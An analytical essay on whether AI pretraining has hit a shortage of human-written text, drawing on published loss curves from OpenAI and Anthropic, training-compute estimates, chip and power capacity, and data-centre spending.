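In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a machine-learning conference that pretraining as people knew it would end, because computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet. Headlines that autumn had already declared scaling over. In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a larger model than GPT-4, and many people found it disappointing. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, believes OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. GPT-5 followed that summer. Each earlier version had used roughly a hundred times the compute of the one before, and another such increase would have put GPT-5 at about 10^27 operations, but Epoch AI estimates that it used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5.

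This fits Sutskever's prediction. But figures from late 2026 suggest a different explanation for GPT-4.5. The table, from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), compares the pretraining loss of four OpenAI models with their scores on an index of overall capability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

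GPT-4.5 did predict text better than GPT-4o. Its loss was 0.028 lower, about a third of the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. But o1 and o3, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering, scored higher on the index with almost the same loss as GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 looked poor mainly because OpenAI had found this cheaper way to make a model useful.

Chips were also in short supply. Josh You estimates that OpenAI had around 500,000 at the start of 2025. A training run of 10^27 operations would have occupied at least 200,000 of them for months, when the company also needed them for its customers and experiments. By the 20-to-1 rule, the same run would have needed 58 trillion tokens, a fifth of the effective stock but more than any developer has disclosed using. Collecting that much good text would have been a large job in itself.

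### OpenAI's loss since 2022

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of 13 of the company's models. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes that laboratories use such figures to agree on common safety limits. The loss figures are also the best public evidence on whether pretraining has stalled.

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model reached about 0.76. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37, 40 and 47 percent for the correct next token.

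Most of the later progress came in a few months. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little despite being almost three years apart, and that improvement resumed with GPT-5.3.

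A text floor could explain the flat stretch, but it explains the steep fall less easily. A developer using the same text and the same methods would see returns shrink further, so OpenAI must have changed something. Pachocki's post mentions the possibility of a "similar avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements" in 2027, which suggests that better methods caused much of the fall in 2026.

The measurements have weaknesses. The test text is code from OpenAI's own codebase, so training on more code, including model-written code, could lower this loss without making a model better at predicting prose. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) mentions the share of code in the training mix as one source of future gains. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this. The philosopher Toby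 Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but adds that OpenAI admits the test set is small.

Anthropic's loss curve makes it less likely that the decline is purely an artefact. In December 2026 its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied to Pachocki by publishing the losses of Claude models since 2023. These also fall over time, with a further sharp drop for an unreleased model from November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) ("Anthropic makes a rare disclosure of its loss curve"). Each company measures loss with its own code, so only the slopes are comparable.

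Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training compute on the horizontal axis. That version would nearly settle whether text was in short supply, but neither company has published it.

Meanwhile, models kept becoming more useful without depending on progress in pretraining. The best score on Epoch AI's capability index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. This acceleration roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, whose extra training needs little human text.

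### Runs of less than 10^26 operations

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discloses that Anthropic used under 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Many took considerably fewer. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that the figure covers both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

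Leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to Transformer. If each A100 did a third of the useful work assumed earlier for a newer chip, GPT-4 took about 2.7 × 10^25 operations. Most Claude models of 2026 therefore used less than four times as much compute as a model from March 2023, whereas fivefold growth a year would have multiplied compute by 125 in three years.

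Under the 20-to-1 rule, a run of 10^26 operations needs only 18 trillion tokens, slightly more than Meta used for Llama 3.1 in 2024. Developers may use more text per parameter, so the next table includes two higher ratios. The first, 60 tokens per active parameter, is Vladimir Nesov's guess for Anthropic's Opus 4 models, made in a reply to backslashN. The second, 200, is the top of the range that Microsoft AI considers close to optimal for its sparse model. The last column assumes that the largest runs use 10^26 operations at the end of 2026 and grow fivefold a year.

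| Tokens per parameter | Text for 10^26 operations | Text for 10^27 operations | Run that needs 300 trillion tokens | Date of that run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 trillion | 58 trillion | 2.7 × 10^28 | Mid-2030 |
| 60 | 32 trillion | 100 trillion | 9 × 10^27 | Autumn 2029 |
| 200 | 58 trillion | 183 trillion | 2.7 × 10^27 | End of 2028 |

Villalobos and colleagues forecast that the stock of human-written text would be fully used by 2028, their median date. At the ratio they used for compute-optimal training, Kaplan's figure makes that date about two years later, but 2030 is still inside their 80 percent interval. Using the full stock by 2028 would now take either much more text per parameter or much larger training runs than Anthropic has described.

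Such runs may exist. Nesov points out that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's biggest models, Fable and Mythos, having used more than 10^26 operations, and he considers a figure of 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5.0. Starting from that figure would make every date in the table eight months earlier. OpenAI and Google have disclosed nothing comparable. Recent evidence for even the fivefold trend is thin, since Epoch AI has little data on closed models after early 2025.

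### Algorithmic progress in place of scale

Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithmic progress, meaning better designs and training methods. The guess in *My picture of the present in AI* is that algorithmic progress accounts for 60 to 80 percent of overall progress. One of Epoch AI's estimates is that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of three each year, with a range of two to six.

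More efficient training methods slow the growth in demand for text. If a new method reaches the same loss with a tenth of the compute and the ratio of tokens to parameters stays the same, the training run needs only about a third of the text. A developer that uses such gains to make its models cheaper can keep improving them for years without a larger training set. A developer that keeps increasing the size of its runs still needs more text, unless the new method also makes better use of each token.

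It is hard to divide progress into percentages for algorithms and compute, partly because some methods help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers in which mixtures of experts improve efficiency by 10 percent at 10^20 operations and fourfold at 10^25. Researchers also need chips to find better methods, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

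### Where the computing power goes

At the chip price used for the text budgets, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million, or 1.4 percent of what Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter of 2026. That quarter's bill was more than twenty times the $433 million the company spent in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

OpenAI's computing capacity has grown just as sharply. The first two rows below come from Epoch AI, which converts the company's chips into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s. The last row is a calculation of how much of that capacity a 90-day run of 10^27 operations would occupy, assuming 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per H100.

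| OpenAI at the end of | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre power | 0.2 GW | 0.6 GW | 1.9 GW |
| H100 equivalents | 100,000 | 400,000 | 1.7 million |
| Share needed for a run of 10^27 | More than all | 80% | 19% |

A shortage of chips is a good explanation for the modest training runs of 2024 and early 2025, but a weaker one for 2026. By then OpenAI could have completed a run of 10^26 operations in under two days if it had stopped all its other computing.

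Most of the chips are used for work other than final training runs. Transformer cites an estimate that 44 percent of OpenAI's compute goes to inference, which means running finished models for users, and the rest goes to research. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs used less than a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. No published estimate for any of the leading laboratories divides the remainder between reinforcement learning, synthetic data and experiments. The available figures for Anthropic give only its total spending on computing, which was $6.8 billion of the $9.7 billion it spent in 2025, according to Epoch AI estimates reposted by Awesome Capital (2026).

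The largest cloud companies spent $156 billion on capital investment in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects $770 billion for the year and over $1 trillion for 2027. Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute and to set up its own data centres, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026).

### Why a data centre keeps its value

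Most of this equipment would still be useful if pretraining stopped growing, because the chips that train a model can also run it, generate practice problems, test new methods or serve another company.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, supplied a real example in 2026. It had built the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis largely for its own models, and then agreed to rent all of it to Anthropic. The site has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. Anthropic is paying up to $15 billion a year for it and part of Colossus 2, as Epoch AI reports. If Colossus 1 accounted for the whole rent, an H100's worth of computing would cost about $5.70 an hour, so the true price is somewhat lower. It may still be well above the $2 assumed here, and Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium.

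Rents across the industry have risen too, by about 30 percent in the first part of 2026. Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI estimate that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year and the capacity to generate them only three- to fourfold, according to *The Epoch Brief*. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) reports that total spending keeps climbing because use is rising faster than the price of each token is falling.

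A text shortage could still hurt a data centre's owner. Customers pay for models that can do more each year, and if scarce text eventually made new models barely better than old ones, demand for tokens could grow more slowly. Chips also lose value as better ones appear. A fall in pretraining would do the owner little harm, because pretraining uses a small share of the capacity, but a fall in demand for AI as a whole would do much more.

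### Electricity, chips and time

In 2024 Epoch AI studied four possible limits on training runs up to 2030: electricity, chip production, data, and delays in moving information around a very large group of chips. It judged that runs of 2 × 10^29 operations would be feasible by then, and that electricity and chips would limit training before data did. By the 20-to-1 rule, a run of that size needs about 820 trillion tokens, nearly three times the effective stock of text, but Epoch AI also counted images and video as part of the data supply. If those cannot replace text, text becomes the first limit, at 2.7 × 10^28 operations, about a seventh of the compute Epoch AI judged feasible.

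A training run on the whole stock of text would take 2.7 × 10^28 operations, and finishing it in nine months would require about 2.9 million H100 equivalents. At OpenAI's 2025 ratio of power to computing, these would draw 3.2 gigawatts, more than the company's entire capacity at the end of that year. But Epoch AI reports that OpenAI expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, the run would use about a quarter of that capacity. Electricity is therefore unlikely to rule out such a run for long, although spreading it over several sites would make it less efficient.

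Nine months is close to the longest run that makes sense. A developer who must finish by a certain date can start early and train for longer, or start late with better chips and methods. If chips improve 1.35-fold a year and algorithms threefold, the two together improve 4.05-fold, and the benefit of a run lasting T years is proportional to

T × 4.05^(−T)

This is greatest when T = 1/ln 4.05, or about 8.6 months, the figure in Epoch AI's analysis. The longest training runs have grown 1.4 times longer each year and should reach that limit around May 2027, though it could happen anywhere from 2025 to 2029. After that, unless developers added chips faster, annual growth in compute would slow from fivefold to about 3.6-fold, and developers would use all the text almost a year later than the projected mid-2030.

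Chip supply could slow growth further. OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to expand faster than the industry because they started with a small share of the world's working AI chips, 15 to 20 percent at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if they had 20 percent and kept growing a third faster than everyone else, they would hold about 80 percent within five years. For them to keep quadrupling their compute after that, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI equipment every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion. New capacity worldwide currently grows about 2.5-fold a year. If training runs grew no faster than that, starting from 10^26 operations, they would not need the whole stock of text until early 2033.

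Money seems to be a less pressing limit for now. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic's expansion as a test case and finds that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

Memory limits models in another way. At one byte per parameter, the 15-trillion-parameter model that suits 300 trillion tokens needs 15 terabytes just to store its parameters, which is the memory of nearly 190 H100s. The chips must also keep moving those parameters from memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic. This problem is easing. According to Epoch AI, capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year by an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. As large models become cheaper to serve, developers have more reason to build them, which increases the need for training text.

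Chinese developers face a tighter chip limit. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

### Two readings of the record

One reading is that text was already scarce and developers found ways around the shortage. Disclosed training sets stopped growing in the spring of 2025, just as chips were becoming plentiful, and OpenAI's loss hardly moved for almost three years. Over the same period, the industry turned to practice with automatic checks, used synthetic text and paid experts billions of dollars for new material, as companies short of good text would. On this view, the fall in loss since February 2026 shows that these workarounds succeeded, and the shortage is easy to miss because developers responded before it became severe.

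The other reading is that text has not been scarce yet. DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens would be enough for a compute-optimal training run over three times the size of Kaplan's figure. Developers had cheaper ways to improve their models than a larger run, and larger models cost more to serve. Training sets have stopped growing, but this is weak evidence that text is scarce, because many of them belong to Chinese companies with few chips. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took only about 10^25 operations, so DeepSeek would probably have run out of computing power before text. Grok 4 also casts some doubt on the first reading. xAI pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, according to Transformer, but it was not markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

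High chip rents show that computing is scarce overall, but they do not decide between the two readings, because much of the demand comes from serving users. A company can be short of chips for its customers while having no new text for a larger pretraining run. The small size of the disclosed runs is better evidence, and it favours the second reading as far as the amount of text is concerned. Good text in particular subjects may have been scarce all along, since 18 trillion tokens can still contain too few worked examples of accounting or surgery.

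A larger run would be a stronger test. Nesov expects Anthropic to start one in January 2027 and guesses that it will take 1.5 × 10^27 operations. It would need 71 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter, or more than 120 trillion at 60. There are roughly 100 trillion distinct tokens of good public text, so at the higher ratio Anthropic would have to repeat some of it or add text from other sources.
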